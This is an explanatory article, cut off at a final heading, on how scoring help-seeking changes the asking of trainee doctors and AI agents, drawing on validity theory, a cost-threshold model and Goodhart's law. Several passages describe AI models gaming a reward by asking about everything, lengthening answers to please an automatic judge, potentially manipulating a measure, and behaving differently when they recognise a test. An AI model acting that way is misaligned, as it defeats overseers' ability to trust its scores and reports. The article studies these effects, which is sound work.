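# When asking for help is scored: strategic asking in trainees and over-deference in AI agents

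## What is scored when asking for help is assessed, and why do the consequences matter?

In supervised work, help-seeking means asking a supervisor or another person for information, advice or a decision during a task. Supervisors of trainee doctors pay attention to it because a trainee who asks at the right moments is safer to leave unsupervised, and people who build AI agents test their systems for the same habit. Scoring this habit can change it. Trainees may call for help less often, or call to look careful. A model rewarded for asking may learn to ask about everything. Research on educational testing, clinical training and AI models bears on how these changes happen and whether the scores remain useful.

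A resident (a doctor in specialist training) is working a night shift. At three in the morning, a patient who had bowel surgery four days ago has a faster pulse than at midnight. Pain would explain it, but so would a leak from the join in the bowel, which needs a surgeon quickly. The resident can treat the pain and check again in an hour, or phone the consultant, the senior doctor responsible for the ward, who is asleep at home.

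A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs code over many steps with little supervision. Suppose a developer tells one to write a job that deletes inactive accounts, but the specification doesn't define "inactive". The agent can assume that it means ninety days without a login and carry on, or it can stop and ask.

The resident and the agent face much the same trade-off. Asking a question takes someone else's time and delays the work. A correct guess avoids both, but after a wrong one the patient may die or the accounts may be lost permanently. Deference means leaving a decision to someone else, whether by asking, escalating, abstaining or handing the task over. Escalating means passing a question or task to a person or system with more authority or knowledge, as a resident does by calling the consultant. Abstaining means declining to answer or act, as an agent does when it makes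 no changes and reports that it cannot tell which accounts to delete.

Supervisors care about these choices because they have to decide whether to let a trainee do a task and with how much supervision, a decision called entrustment. In medical training, the task is often an entrustable professional activity (EPA), a defined unit of professional work that a trainee may do unsupervised once competent. Running a surgical ward overnight could be one. A consultant who goes home cannot check each decision, and no examination covers everything that could happen overnight. If the resident reliably notices when a case is beyond them and calls for help, the consultant can accept gaps in the resident's knowledge. The same reasoning applies to a developer who leaves an agent running for an afternoon. But a resident who calls at all the right moments is still not ready for the ward if they cannot keep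 a patient breathing for the ten minutes until help arrives.

### From a phone call to a score

Suppose the resident makes thirty important decisions in a night and would get some of them wrong without help. A resident who asks well calls about those decisions. Discrimination measures how well requests for help separate the cases that would have gone wrong from those that would not. A silent error is an error in a case where the resident asked nobody.

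No supervisor can observe all of this. When the resident calls, the consultant makes the decision, so nobody sees what the resident would have done alone. When the resident does not call and the patient does well, the supervisor can't tell from the record whether that was skill or luck. So supervisors score something easier to observe, such as the number of calls, or whether the calls seemed sensible the next morning. For an AI agent, the measure might be the share of deliberately incomplete specifications on which it stopped to ask. Testers can also run an agent again on the same task with asking switched off and see what it does, which nobody can do with a resident and a patient.

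These stand-ins can miss most of what matters. Two residents might each face thirty decisions, five of which would go wrong without help, and each call for help on six. A count of calls gives them the same score even if one resident called about all five and the other called about only one, leaving four silent errors.

### Feedback, selection and training

What a score does to asking depends on what people do with it, and on who or what is in a position to respond.

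The mildest use of an assessment is feedback. The consultant tells the resident in the morning that the call about the pulse was right and that the one about a borderline potassium result could have waited. The resident can learn from this which problems justify a call, but also which consultants mind being woken. A coding agent receives feedback as text added to its instructions or working notes, and the developer may also rewrite the instructions in response. Neither changes the underlying model's numerical parameters, which were set in earlier training.

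In selection, the score decides who gets something. A training committee may use ratings to choose which residents take nights unsupervised. Residents can foresee this from the first day, which makes strategic asking possible: choosing whether, how or whom to ask partly for the effect on one's assessment. A company that picks one of two AI models by their results on an escalation test is also selecting, but losing does not change the losing model. Users see different behaviour because they get a different model. Both models' developers, however, can foresee the next comparison and may build their next versions to do well on it. A model may also show evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises, or says it suspects, that it is being tested. It could then behave differently in a test even if nobody trains it on the result.

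Only an AI model can be trained directly on its score for asking. In reinforcement learning, behaviour that earns a numerical reward becomes more likely, and a developer can use the score as that reward. Each round of training then moves the model towards whatever earned points, whether or not it showed good judgement, and the model need not foresee the reward for this to happen. If nearly every practice task is missing some detail, a model that always asks earns almost as much as one that judges well when to ask.

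A resident and a model can therefore both ask for help too often, but for different reasons, so a remedy for one may not work for the other. A programme director might persuade residents that their ratings will not count against them, while a developer would have to change the model's reward or its mix of practice tasks.

### Validity belongs to a use

Whether any such score deserves trust depends on its validity. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint code of three American professional bodies, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends that definition and uses a legal case to show why validity depends on how scores are used. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests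 to select employees for higher-level jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on Black workers, and the company had no evidence that the scores were related to job performance. The tests may have measured intelligence quite well, but that did not make them valid for selecting employees.

An asking score therefore has to be validated separately for each use. A morning-after rating may be good enough for feedback, where a mistake leads to a slightly misguided conversation, but far too weak a basis for deciding who runs the ward.

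*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) restates an account of validity that Messick had published as a book chapter in 1989. Later writers in the field mostly build on this account or argue with it. Messick used "score" very broadly to mean any summary of regularities in performance, including ratings and clinical appraisals, and allowed for scores that describe groups, environments and objects as well as persons. This definition covers a consultant's note on a resident's calls, and it extends easily to a tester's tally of an agent's questions.

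According to Messick, an assessment can fail by being too narrow or too broad. It is too narrow when it leaves out part of the construct, the attribute that assessors want the score to reflect. He called this construct underrepresentation. A log of calls to the consultant has this fault if it omits the times when the resident asked an experienced nurse. An assessment is too broad when something unrelated to the construct affects the score, which is construct-irrelevant variance. This can lower scores, as when a poor reader does badly on a test of subject knowledge because of the wording. A resident may likewise score lower because the consultant shouts at people who wake him. It can also raise scores, as in Messick's example of a musician who does well at sight-reading because the piece is already familiar. A coding agent has the same unearned advantage if it encountered the test's incomplete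 specifications during training.

What counts as irrelevant depends on how the construct is defined, and Messick acknowledged that people will disagree about this. He noted that skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power". The same problem arises when asking for help is assessed. The courage to wake a bad-tempered consultant is irrelevant variance if the construct is knowing when one needs help, but it is relevant if the construct is being safe to work alone at night, because a resident who knows that something is wrong but is afraid to call is no safer than one who has noticed nothing.

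He also wanted evidence that people taking an assessment use the mental processes it claims to sample, such as evidence from having them think aloud. Two residents' calls about the pulse can have identical entries in the log even though one resident rang because she had thought of a possible leak and the other because two hours had passed since his last call and he wanted to seem attentive.

Messick treated the effects of testing as one of six aspects of validity, not as a separate type called "consequential validity". That term is still used for the part of a validity argument that concerns the effects of giving an assessment and using its scores. For Messick, bad effects count against the validity of a use only when they trace back to something the assessment omits or wrongly includes. Suppose a resident asks for help badly, gets an accurate low rating and loses her unsupervised nights.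 The loss harms her, but whether a low rating should have that effect is a matter of policy. If she loses those nights because the rating form penalises frequent calls and she happened to have the sickest patients, the harm comes from a flaw in the measurement.

### The argument from a score to a decision

Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* offers a more orderly method. The evaluator writes out the inferences that lead from a person's responses to the conclusion, along with the assumptions behind them, and then checks whether the argument is complete and each part is plausible. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016), a primer for teachers in the health professions, sets out four inferences in Kane's scheme. They apply to asking for help as follows.

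- Scoring: the rating or log captures what mattered in the resident's asking on a given occasion, or in the agent's question on a given task.
- Generalisation: the nights or tasks in the sample, taken together, stand for the whole range of situations that the assessment is about.
- Extrapolation: asking under assessment reflects asking in ordinary work, when nobody is keeping score.
- Decision: asking of that quality is a sound basis for what happens next, such as handing over the ward or letting the agent delete accounts without review.

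The last inference can fail without invalidating the others. For example, a score can accurately describe how a resident asks for help and still be a poor reason to let the consultant go home.

Cook and Hatala advise assessors to find the weakest assumption in the argument and test it first. When asking for help is scored, a good candidate is the assumption that people and models will keep asking in the same way once the score has a use. This assumption is part of the extrapolation, and studies done before the score is used may not settle it. According to Cook and Hatala, validity evidence strictly applies only to the purpose, context and group of learners it came from. If a study shows that residents' calls track real danger when the calls have no consequences for them, its evidence therefore applies only to residents in that situation.

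An assessment is an intervention in the sense that it affects the people who take it. Cook and Hatala suggest that researchers examine effects such as the preparation a test prompts, changes in the length of training, stress and anxiety. They compare educational tests with diagnostic ones, which can be accurate and still harm people. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it often leads to needless biopsies and worry, and because treating the cancers it finds often does not improve the outcome. In *Validity in the Next Era of Assessment*, Kinnear, St-Onge and colleagues expect consequences to become central to validity arguments in health professions education, though this is a forecast, and partly a plea, without new data.

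### The case for keeping consequences out

Other theorists think this makes the word "validity" cover far too much. *A Misunderstood Grail* (Popham, 2008) defines validity as the accuracy of an inference drawn from a test-taker's score about that person. What happens to the person afterwards plays no part in the definition. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) is narrower still, calling a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. On this view, validity is a fact about how the test works, like the fact that a thermometer responds to heat.

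The main argument for separating the meaning of a test score from its use is that the two questions need different evidence, and a good answer to one cannot make up for a bad answer to the other. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, gives the example of a biology examination that pupils must pass to finish high school. If the requirement led more pupils to stay in school, that might be a good reason to keep it, but it would not support the claim that the examination matches the biology curriculum. Cizek also notes that nobody has ever produced the single overall judgement of meaning and use that Messick's definition calls for. Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein’s validity monster*, make the same objection in philosophical terms. They treat what a test measures, how anyone can know this, and whether to use it as questions of ontology, epistemology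 and ethics, and argue that the answers cannot be added into a total. They acknowledge that decisions based on tests can profoundly influence people's lives, but they want those decisions debated separately from validity.

The objectors have a fair case about the definition, since dismissing a resident does not change what her score meant. Shepard's reply is largely about audiences. Testing experts have taught courts, parents and employers to take "valid" to mean "adequate for its purpose", so experts who switch to a narrower meaning without saying so will mislead them. This is a good reason to use the word carefully with a committee that is about to decide someone's career, but it does not show that the narrower concept is confused.

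This dispute matters much less for scores of asking than one might expect. Cizek also uses the PSA test, but draws the opposite conclusion from it. He quotes another measurement scholar, William Mehrens, who argues that whether a raised reading accurately indicates cancer is a separate question from what follows from treatment. The two are easy to separate for PSA because the level in a man's blood does not depend on what his doctor plans to do about it. But how often a resident calls for help may well depend on how the score will be used. When the use of a score changes the behaviour being scored, that consequence helps cause the result instead of only following it.

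Popham's definition then covers the problem. If a resident rings because the committee counts calls, the inference "this resident recognises her limits" becomes less accurate. Borsboom and colleagues' definition covers the extreme case, in which every resident rings about everything, so differences in judgement no longer produce differences in the score and the test has stopped measuring judgement. Intermediate cases are harder for their definition. Shepard complains that it has no good way to handle a score with several causes, and asks whether anyone would accept an intelligence test whose results depended both on intelligence and on chances to practise similar questions. A resident's record has the same problem when it reflects partly judgement and partly concern for the record. Borsboom and colleagues might prefer to call this bias and keep "validity" for the bare causal link, but it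 would still be a defect in the measurement that good policy could not fix.

Cizek concedes something close to this. He recounts an experiment, described by the psychologist Robert Guion in 1980, in which men and women packed golf balls into cartons from an assembly line. When the line was set very close, the men, who had longer arms on average, were too cramped to work fast, and more of them failed. The failures were a consequence of the test, and they revealed that arm length was affecting a score for packing speed. Cizek insists that the scores were still accurate about who packed faster under those conditions. Similarly, a record of scored asking may accurately describe how a resident asks when someone is scoring, but the consultant wants to know how the resident asks on nights when no one is.

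Cizek regards such cases as rare. He recommends that assessors first establish what a score means and then decide, mostly separately, whether to use it. That order works for the golf-ball line, because a careful designer could have measured the workers' arms in advance. It fails if the use itself creates the flaw. A score for asking for help could pass every check in a pilot study and then lose its meaning in the first year that promotions depend on it, so assessors would have to examine its meaning again once it was in use.

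### Four possible distortions

Suppressed asking occurs when a resident doesn't make requests for help that they would have made if nobody were scoring them. Some of these requests were unnecessary, and losing them does no harm. Others would have caught an error that now goes unnoticed. Until something goes visibly wrong, a supervisor can't tell whether a resident has stopped calling because of the scoring or because they no longer need help.

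Performed asking means making extra requests for help for the sake of appearance. For example, a resident might call a consultant at ten in the evening, while the consultant is still up, to ask a question she can already answer. Suppressing requests and performing them both count as strategic asking when a person does so with the assessment in mind. A model can also ask too few questions, or merely ritual ones, because training rewarded that pattern, so the pattern alone is not evidence of a motive.

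Over-deference means deferring when the trainee or agent would have done well enough alone, so that asking does more harm than it prevents. It can happen without any wish to impress. A resident who fears blame may pass every decision to a senior doctor, and a model may defer too often because it was rewarded for asking questions whether or not the task called for them. Most of the burden falls on the people who have to answer.

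Loss of discrimination is the hardest to detect by counting requests, because the number may stay the same even when requests are no longer made in the cases that need them. An agent that asks about the file name and the date format, then guesses that "inactive" means ninety days and deletes the accounts, has asked at least as often as one that asked what "inactive" meant.

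## How does a reward or penalty change what a request for help tells the supervisor?

A request for help is informative only if the person or agent does not ask every time. If a coding agent stops to ask what "inactive" means in a specification only when it is very unsure, the developer can infer from its question that the specification has a serious gap. The developer could not infer this if the agent stopped before every task. How unsure the agent has to be before it asks depends partly on what it gains or loses by asking, which a score can change.

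### The ask threshold

Suppose asking causes a loss of c, counting the supervisor's time and the delay, and prevents an error that would cause a loss of L. An agent that acts alone with a probability p of being wrong has an expected loss of p × L, so it should ask when p × L is more than c, which means when p exceeds c/L. That ratio is the ask threshold, the probability of error above which a person or system asks instead of acting alone. If an error causes ten times as much loss as an interruption, the threshold is 10%.

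The rule goes back to Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which concerned pattern-recognition machines that may decline to classify a doubtful item. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with the underlying model, in which each misclassification and each refusal carries a penalty, and states that the solution is to refuse when the expected penalty for classifying exceeds the penalty for refusing. If a person takes over the refused items, refusing is a way of asking for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same rule for language-model agents but state it in terms of the probability of being right. If the penalty is 1 for asking and 10 for a mistake, the agent acts alone only when it is at least 90% likely to be correct.

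If the supervisor gives a bonus b for each request, the bonus offsets part of c, and the threshold for asking falls to (c − b)/L. A penalty adds to c and raises the threshold. Neither changes how well the agent can tell risky cases from safe ones.

### A worked example

In this example, an interruption counts as a loss of 1 and an error as a loss of 10. Of the agent's cases, 60% carry a 2% risk of error, 20% carry an 8% risk, 15% carry a 20% risk and 5% carry a 50% risk. An agent that never asked for help would get 8.3% of its cases wrong. The table gives the results under four scoring schemes. The loss per case includes interruptions and errors but not the bonus or penalty, which is only points.

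| Score for asking | Ask threshold | Share of cases in which it asks | Mean risk when it asks | Mean risk when it does not | Silent errors per 100 cases | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 27.5% | 3.5% | 2.8 | 0.48 |
| Bonus of 0.5 | 5% | 40% | 17.8% | 2.0% | 1.2 | 0.52 |
| Bonus of 1 | 0% | 100% | 8.3% | – | 0 | 1.00 |
| Penalty of 2 | 30% | 5% | 50% | 6.1% | 5.8 | 0.63 |

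With a bonus of 0.5, the agent also asks about the cases with an 8% risk. Silent errors fall by more than half, but the supervisor answers twice as many questions, and a typical question now comes from a much safer case. A bonus of 1 fully offsets the loss from asking, so the agent asks about everything. The supervisor then learns from each request only that the risk is 8.3%, which she could have worked out without it. She would be better off with an agent that could not ask at all, in which case her loss would be 0.83 per case.

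The penalty makes a request more informative, whereas the reward makes it less informative. A request now means even odds of an error, so the supervisor should respond immediately. But the agent stays silent in 95 cases out of 100, and its silence is less safe than before, because 6.1% of those cases go wrong, up from 3.5%.

The damage from a reward is easier to see than the damage from a penalty. The supervisor receives the surplus questions that a reward produces and will probably complain about them. Under the penalty, she gets a quarter as many questions as before and nearly all of them look justified, so the agent seems to have improved to anyone who reviews only the requests.

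The result depends on the size of the bonus or penalty and on the mix of cases, so the example does not show that penalties are worse than bonuses in general. The agent's behaviour also changes in jumps because there are only four levels of risk. A bonus of 0.1 changes nothing, and a penalty of 4 stops the agent from asking altogether.

Some performance measures contain a penalty of this kind. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated household robots that can ask a person what help is wanted before acting. Its measure, clarification utility, divides the share of correct actions by one plus the number of questions per step. An extra question raises the score only if its chance of turning a wrong action into a right one is greater than the robot's current score. A more competent robot therefore has a higher ask threshold, however harmful an error would be. In the simulations,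 guessing went wrong often enough that robots that asked outscored robots that could not. In the worked example, though, an agent that never asks scores 0.917, while one that asks only about the cases with a 50% risk of error scores 0.897. The measure would rank the agent that never asks higher even if a wrong guess could delete somebody's accounts.

### What the example assumes

The calculation assumes that the agent knows its own risk in every case. Real agents estimate it, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are estimates. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant error in the estimate moves the effective threshold by the size of the error. An agent that underestimates its risk by 20 percentage points will therefore ask in exactly the same cases as a well-calibrated agent facing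 the penalty of 2. The supervisor cannot tell from the requests alone whether an agent is reluctant to ask or overconfident, and removing the penalty would help only if it is reluctant.

Errors of estimation are also uneven in practice. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and the moderation of Wikipedia comments, and inferred models' beliefs about their own accuracy from how often the models escalated. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, put its accuracy at 80% on average when the true figure was 78%, but it was 38 points too pessimistic on one set of loan cases and 27 points too optimistic on one set of comments. No single bonus or penalty could correct both errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, an older paper on pattern recognition, addresses this sort of problem by setting a separate threshold for each class of item, and reports better results than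 Chow's rule on remote-sensing images.

The example also assumes that the supervisor is always right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops this assumption in a model of a small AI system that can hand its work to a larger one. If the larger system is right with probability q, the ask threshold at the end of the task rises from c/L to c/L + (1 − q). With a supervisor who is right 95% of the time, the threshold in the worked example is 15%, and the unscored agent still asks about the same cases. But over-asking caused by a reward does more harm, because the supervisor gets 5% of the safest cases wrong, compared with 2% for the agent alone. Shaikh assumes that the supervisor's chance of being right does not depend on how hard the agent finds the case. This is doubtful for doctors, since a patient who baffles the resident may well baffle the consultant.

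The resident with the surgical patient can also treat the pain and look again in an hour, and by then the pulse may have settled the question. Shaikh counts this as an option value of waiting and finds that the best policy's threshold then changes as the work goes on. Asking can also help later. He and colleagues' system keeps the person's answers in the robot's memory for the following days, and a resident who calls about a borderline potassium result may not need to call about the next one. Asking more in the early weeks can therefore make sense, even beyond what c/L alone would justify.

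The unscored agent in the example takes full account of the burden of each interruption, but many residents won't. If a resident gives no weight to the consultant's sleep, asking has no downside for him and he rings about everything. A penalty of 1 would then bring him to the right threshold. Scoring can correct asking as well as distort it, but the supervisor has to know roughly what the person's threshold was before scoring.

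### Four ways a score can come apart from judgement

In the example, the score rewards requests for help, but the supervisor wants good judgement. What tends to follow is usually called Goodhart's law. Its familiar version holds that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when someone tries to use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

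*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that the law's slogan combines. In each, someone uses a proxy (here, the asking score) to pursue a goal (here, asking in the right cases), and doing so breaks the relationship between the proxy and the goal.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever people select on an inexact measure. A high asking score reflects partly good judgement and partly luck, such as a run of cases in which the danger was obvious, so picking the top scorers also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone. The effect is easy to allow for. If half the variation in scores is noise, a model that scores ten points above average is probably about five points better than average.

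In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal within the observed range but not beyond it. Suppose a hospital in the worked example studies residents who are reluctant to ask for help, some of whom ask in 5% of cases and others in 20%. Those who ask more have lower costs (0.48 versus 0.63), so the hospital concludes that asking is good and rewards it. The residents then ask in 40% of cases and eventually in all of them, and costs rise to 0.52 and then 1.00. The study was accurate about the residents in it, but none of them asked too much.

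Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a proxy directly, bypassing whatever connected it to the goal. Residents who spot danger early may call for help more often, so calls and good judgement go together. If a programme director then requires at least three calls a night, residents will make the calls, but the requirement won't make them better at spotting danger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against an imperfect automatic judge, gives a similar example involving answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, the judge may learn to score longer answers higher, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

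Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with aims of its own. The standard example, which may be legend, is a bounty that the British authorities in colonial India offered for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras and kill them for the reward. A resident does much the same when, because the committee counts calls, she phones with a question she can already answer. A language model would have to manipulate the measure actively to do this. The 2022 study described its own models as too weak for that, but expected later ones to become capable of it and warned against extrapolating its results to them.

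The harm from pushing a score higher can depend on how the gap between the score and the goal is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the strong form becomes more likely when the gap has a long tail, meaning that very large discrepancies are not especially rare. If an escalation test contains few tasks on which asking is wrong, an agent that asks about everything gets a very high score, which is a large discrepancy of this kind. The harder a company searches for the highest score, the more likely it is to end up with that agent.

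### Rewarding the part of the job that shows

Goodhart's law concerns a single measure and a single goal, but a resident's night has many parts and the score covers only one of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer can measure only some parts of a job. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and spoken expression in favour of the basic skills on the test. In the model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, so paying more for performance on one draws attention away from the rest. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the incentive on the measurable one should therefore be. In some conditions the best contract is a fixed wage that ignores measured performance, even though good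 measures of some of the work exist and workers respond strongly to them.

A request for help is easy to record, but it is much harder to record whether a resident examined the patient properly before calling or was right not to call. If only the request earns credit, a resident with twenty minutes to spare does better by making another call than by going back to the bedside. The model implies that a supervisor who cannot measure the examination or the decision not to call should attach little reward to calling, and perhaps none.

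Their other remedy is to give the measurable tasks to one worker and the unmeasurable ones to another. This works poorly for asking for help, because the decision to call depends on what the resident found at the bedside. Whoever makes that decision needs to have done the examination or to trust someone who did.

### Selection, shaping and foresight

The same bonus can affect behaviour in different ways, and which variants of Goodhart's law apply depends partly on how it does so. Regressional and extremal effects can occur whenever someone makes choices based on a score. Causal effects require an intervention, and adversarial effects require an agent that responds to pursue its own aims.

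When a company selects a model, it gets whatever ask threshold that model already has, and these thresholds differ widely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a simple prediction rule was for the case at hand, but not yet how serious an error would be, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. The estimate was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, which correspond to ask thresholds of roughly 47% and 9%. If these were sharp cut-offs, GPT-5-nano would fall in the worked example's row with no score and GPT-5-mini in the row with the penalty of 2, though nobody had penalised GPT-5-mini for asking. The models' real behaviour was noisier than this. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the estimate was above 100%, so the fitted line implies that it would escalate more than half the time even when it is certain to be right. A company that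 released whichever model escalated most would tend to choose a model like this.

Shaping, as in reinforcement learning, changes the model itself, and the result depends on whether the model can distinguish levels of risk. A model that recognises the four levels will move towards the threshold in the table. One that cannot distinguish them can only compare always asking with never asking. Without a bonus, never asking has the lower loss, at 0.83 against 1.00, but any bonus above 0.17 reverses this. A bonus of 0.5 therefore raises the rate of asking from 20% to 40% in a model that can distinguish the levels, and from 0% to 100% in one that cannot. If a model asks about everything, the bonus may be too high, or the model may be unable to tell which cases are risky. A trained model also keeps its new threshold after the scoring stops, because its parameters no longer change. It may therefore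 ask for help in the same way in a test as in ordinary work, unless it recognises the test, and still be wrong in both.

Because trainees can foresee a score, a resident's threshold for calling for help shifts with the penalty he expects. A rumour that the committee dislikes frequent callers can make him call less often, even if the committee has never counted calls. On a night when he is sure that nobody is scoring his calls, his threshold may return to its earlier level.

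Trainees also differ in how easily they can change their behaviour to improve a score. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ both in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can exaggerate it. As the stakes rise, their behaviour reveals more about their ability to exaggerate and less about what they would naturally do. The paper adds that showing the behaviour to a new observer can make it less informative to existing ones. A consultant who uses the call log to give feedback may find it less useful once the hospital sends a copy to the promotions committee, even though the consultant has changed nothing.

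Some concern for reputation can make asking more useful, however. Catonini and Stepanov (2016), in *Reputation and Information Aggregation*, analyse a decision-maker who wants to look expert and can consult advisers who want the same. If she cares very little about her reputation, she is tempted to ask regardless of what she already knows, which weakens the advisers' incentive to answer truthfully. If she cares a great deal, she has no incentive to ask. In their model, asking is most useful when her concern is between these extremes, so that she has something to lose by asking but not so much that she keeps quiet.

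## Do trainee doctors change their requests for help when they feel judged?

When a resident calls a consultant for help, the consultant forms an opinion of the resident. That opinion can reach a training committee months later as a remark about the resident's confidence or judgement. Several groups of researchers have asked trainees how this affects their requests for help. None of the hospitals and practices they studied scored these requests, but the doctors who answered them often assessed the trainees as well.

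### How trainees protect their credibility

In *Preserving professional credibility*, Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009) studied teaching teams on general medical wards and in emergency departments at three Canadian hospitals. They observed the teams for 216 hours and briefly interviewed members afterwards. They then held 36 longer interviews, using video scenes to draw out influences that people might not mention unprompted. The 124 participants were 57 residents, 28 medical students, 31 senior doctors and eight nurses.

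Clinical factors, such as the importance of the question and whether the problem was within their scope of practice, influenced the trainees' requests for help. So did the supervisor's availability and approachability, and the trainee's own skill, wish for independence and concern about evaluation. Trainees felt that asking too often or inappropriately threatened their credibility. They protected it by building a case for the importance of a request, saving requests for a good moment, making a plan before asking, and directing questions to particular members of the team.

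All four can be forms of strategic asking, but they affect the patient and the supervisor differently. A resident who works out a plan for the patient with the fast pulse before phoning has probably thought harder about the case, and the consultant learns more from the call. If she saves the question for the morning round instead, a bowel leak has several more hours to do damage. If she asks a nurse, she may get a good answer, but the consultant never finds out she was unsure.

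*'It's a Cultural Expectation...' The Pressure on Medical Trainees to Work Independently*, a companion paper by the same group, attributes the pressure not to ask for help partly to heavy workloads and constant evaluations, and partly to trainees' wish to claim the identity of a doctor, which they associated with autonomous high achievers. If this explanation is right, removing evaluation would relieve only some of the pressure, because a resident who believes that real doctors manage alone may hesitate to call even a consultant who has no say in her career. Both papers report the same hours of observation and number of long interviews, so they probably draw on the same fieldwork.

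### Asking as a performance

For *An act of performance* (2021), Jansen, Stalmeijer and colleagues interviewed 18 residents at Amsterdam's university hospitals. Nine were near the start of specialist training and nine were in their fifth or sixth year. Some were reluctant to use the term "help-seeking" or said that they never asked for help, so the interviewer began by talking about "checking" and "consulting".

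The residents believed that supervisors would judge their competence by how, when and what they asked, and that this could improve or harm their assessments. In their accounts, safe patient care came first, but they also weighed their wish to show independence, keep their credibility and be accepted by the team. Minor problems, such as a slightly abnormal laboratory result, were especially awkward to ask about. Residents recognised that asking was generally safer, but felt that a doctor at their stage should be able to manage alone.

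One resident described being a "chameleon" who adapted questions and ways of working to what others seemed to expect, and admitted to "acting a little bit". The acting could have meant asking questions without needing the answers, but it could equally have meant wording a real question well or keeping quiet about a doubt.

Residents, particularly juniors, also rehearsed their requests by asking nurses or fellow residents whether a heart tracing looked abnormal, or whether a problem justified calling a supervisor at all. Jansen and colleagues compare this to the sociologist Erving Goffman's account of social life as theatre, in which people prepare backstage for what they will show an audience. The supervisor then hears only the questions that remain, in a more polished form, so a consultant who judges a resident by them is partly judging the advice of the resident's colleagues.

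Rehearsal may still help patients, since an experienced nurse can notice something a new doctor has missed. Residents also turn to colleagues for reasons other than protecting their image. One took questions about ultrasound to a fellow resident who was better at it than the supervisor. A record of whom a resident asked would not show why the resident chose that person.

### Whether the worry is justified

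Trainees' concerns about how supervisors view their requests for help may be justified. Wiese, Kilty and Bennett (2018), in *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, reviewed 90 papers on how trainees and senior doctors work together, 17 of which contributed to their account of seeking support. They concluded that asking too often can damage a trainee's credibility and lead to worse evaluations from supervisors. Trainees who requested help also tended to be supervised more closely and have fewer chances to act for themselves.

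Closer supervision can be fair, because a consultant who learns that a resident is out of her depth should watch her more carefully. But it gives residents good reason to expect that asking for help may reduce their independence. However, Wiese and colleagues found that trainees' awareness of their own limits made supervisors more willing to entrust work to them, and that trainees could present themselves as responsible professionals by asking for help. A resident has to guess whether the next call will look like good judgement or weakness, which may depend on the consultant on duty.

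The review is broader than any single interview study, but 67 of its 90 papers were qualitative, so most of its evidence is of the same kind. It also left out general practice and formal workplace assessment. According to the review, a supervisor's intolerance may discourage requests only when the need for help is unclear. That would limit the harm in obvious emergencies, but the need is unclear for the resident with the bowel patient.

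Fear of asking for help can be stronger when a trainee's career depends on the people they ask. Young doctors in the Netherlands work for about three and a half years after medical school before starting specialist training, and senior doctors use that time to judge whether they are suitable. Galema, Wietasch and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Junior Residents’ Barriers in Mobilizing Social Capital and Their Coping*, interviewed 29 junior residents, 13 of whom had not yet started specialist training. Residents worried that asking certain supervisors or programme directors for help could lose them a training post. Some put off requests until they were absolutely necessary, combined several problems into one request to ask less often, or went to nurses and senior residents instead.

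A count of requests may reveal little about how much help a resident needed, because residents can bundle several questions into one call. A resident who saves three questions for a single call looks more independent in the log than one who asks them in three calls, although both needed the same help. If one of the saved questions was urgent, the resident may also have asked it too late.

Galema and colleagues also describe requests so indirect that the supervisor might not have recognised them. One resident told the supervisor about having a critically ill patient and no longer being on call, but never explicitly asked for someone to come. The researchers treat such cases mainly as a communication problem, since junior residents were still learning how to make requests. Fear of judgement and inexperience would both produce the same vague phone call, so this incident is not clear evidence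 of either.

In some of the interviews, residents placed notes representing other people on a diagram, with the most accessible nearest the centre. Supervisors made up 45% of the people in the outermost circle when help had been hard to get and 37% when it had been easy. These figures are based on only 15 and seven placements, respectively. Supervisors also appeared close to the centre in some diagrams, often when the resident already knew them from another job or role, so formal power over a trainee does not alone determine whether the trainee will ask. One resident, for example, found it easier to approach a supervisor who also supervised the resident's research.

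A study of organisations by Stephen Borgatti and Rob Cross also provides contrary evidence from outside medicine. It found that people sought information from colleagues whose knowledge they were aware of, valued and could reach in time. The perceived downsides of asking did not predict whom they approached. Galema and colleagues built on this study and propose that its model should give more weight to power in medical training. Their interviews support this as a hypothesis, but residents can often mention a downside that has little effect on whom they ask, and 29 interviews can't measure that effect.

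### What happens when a patient is listening

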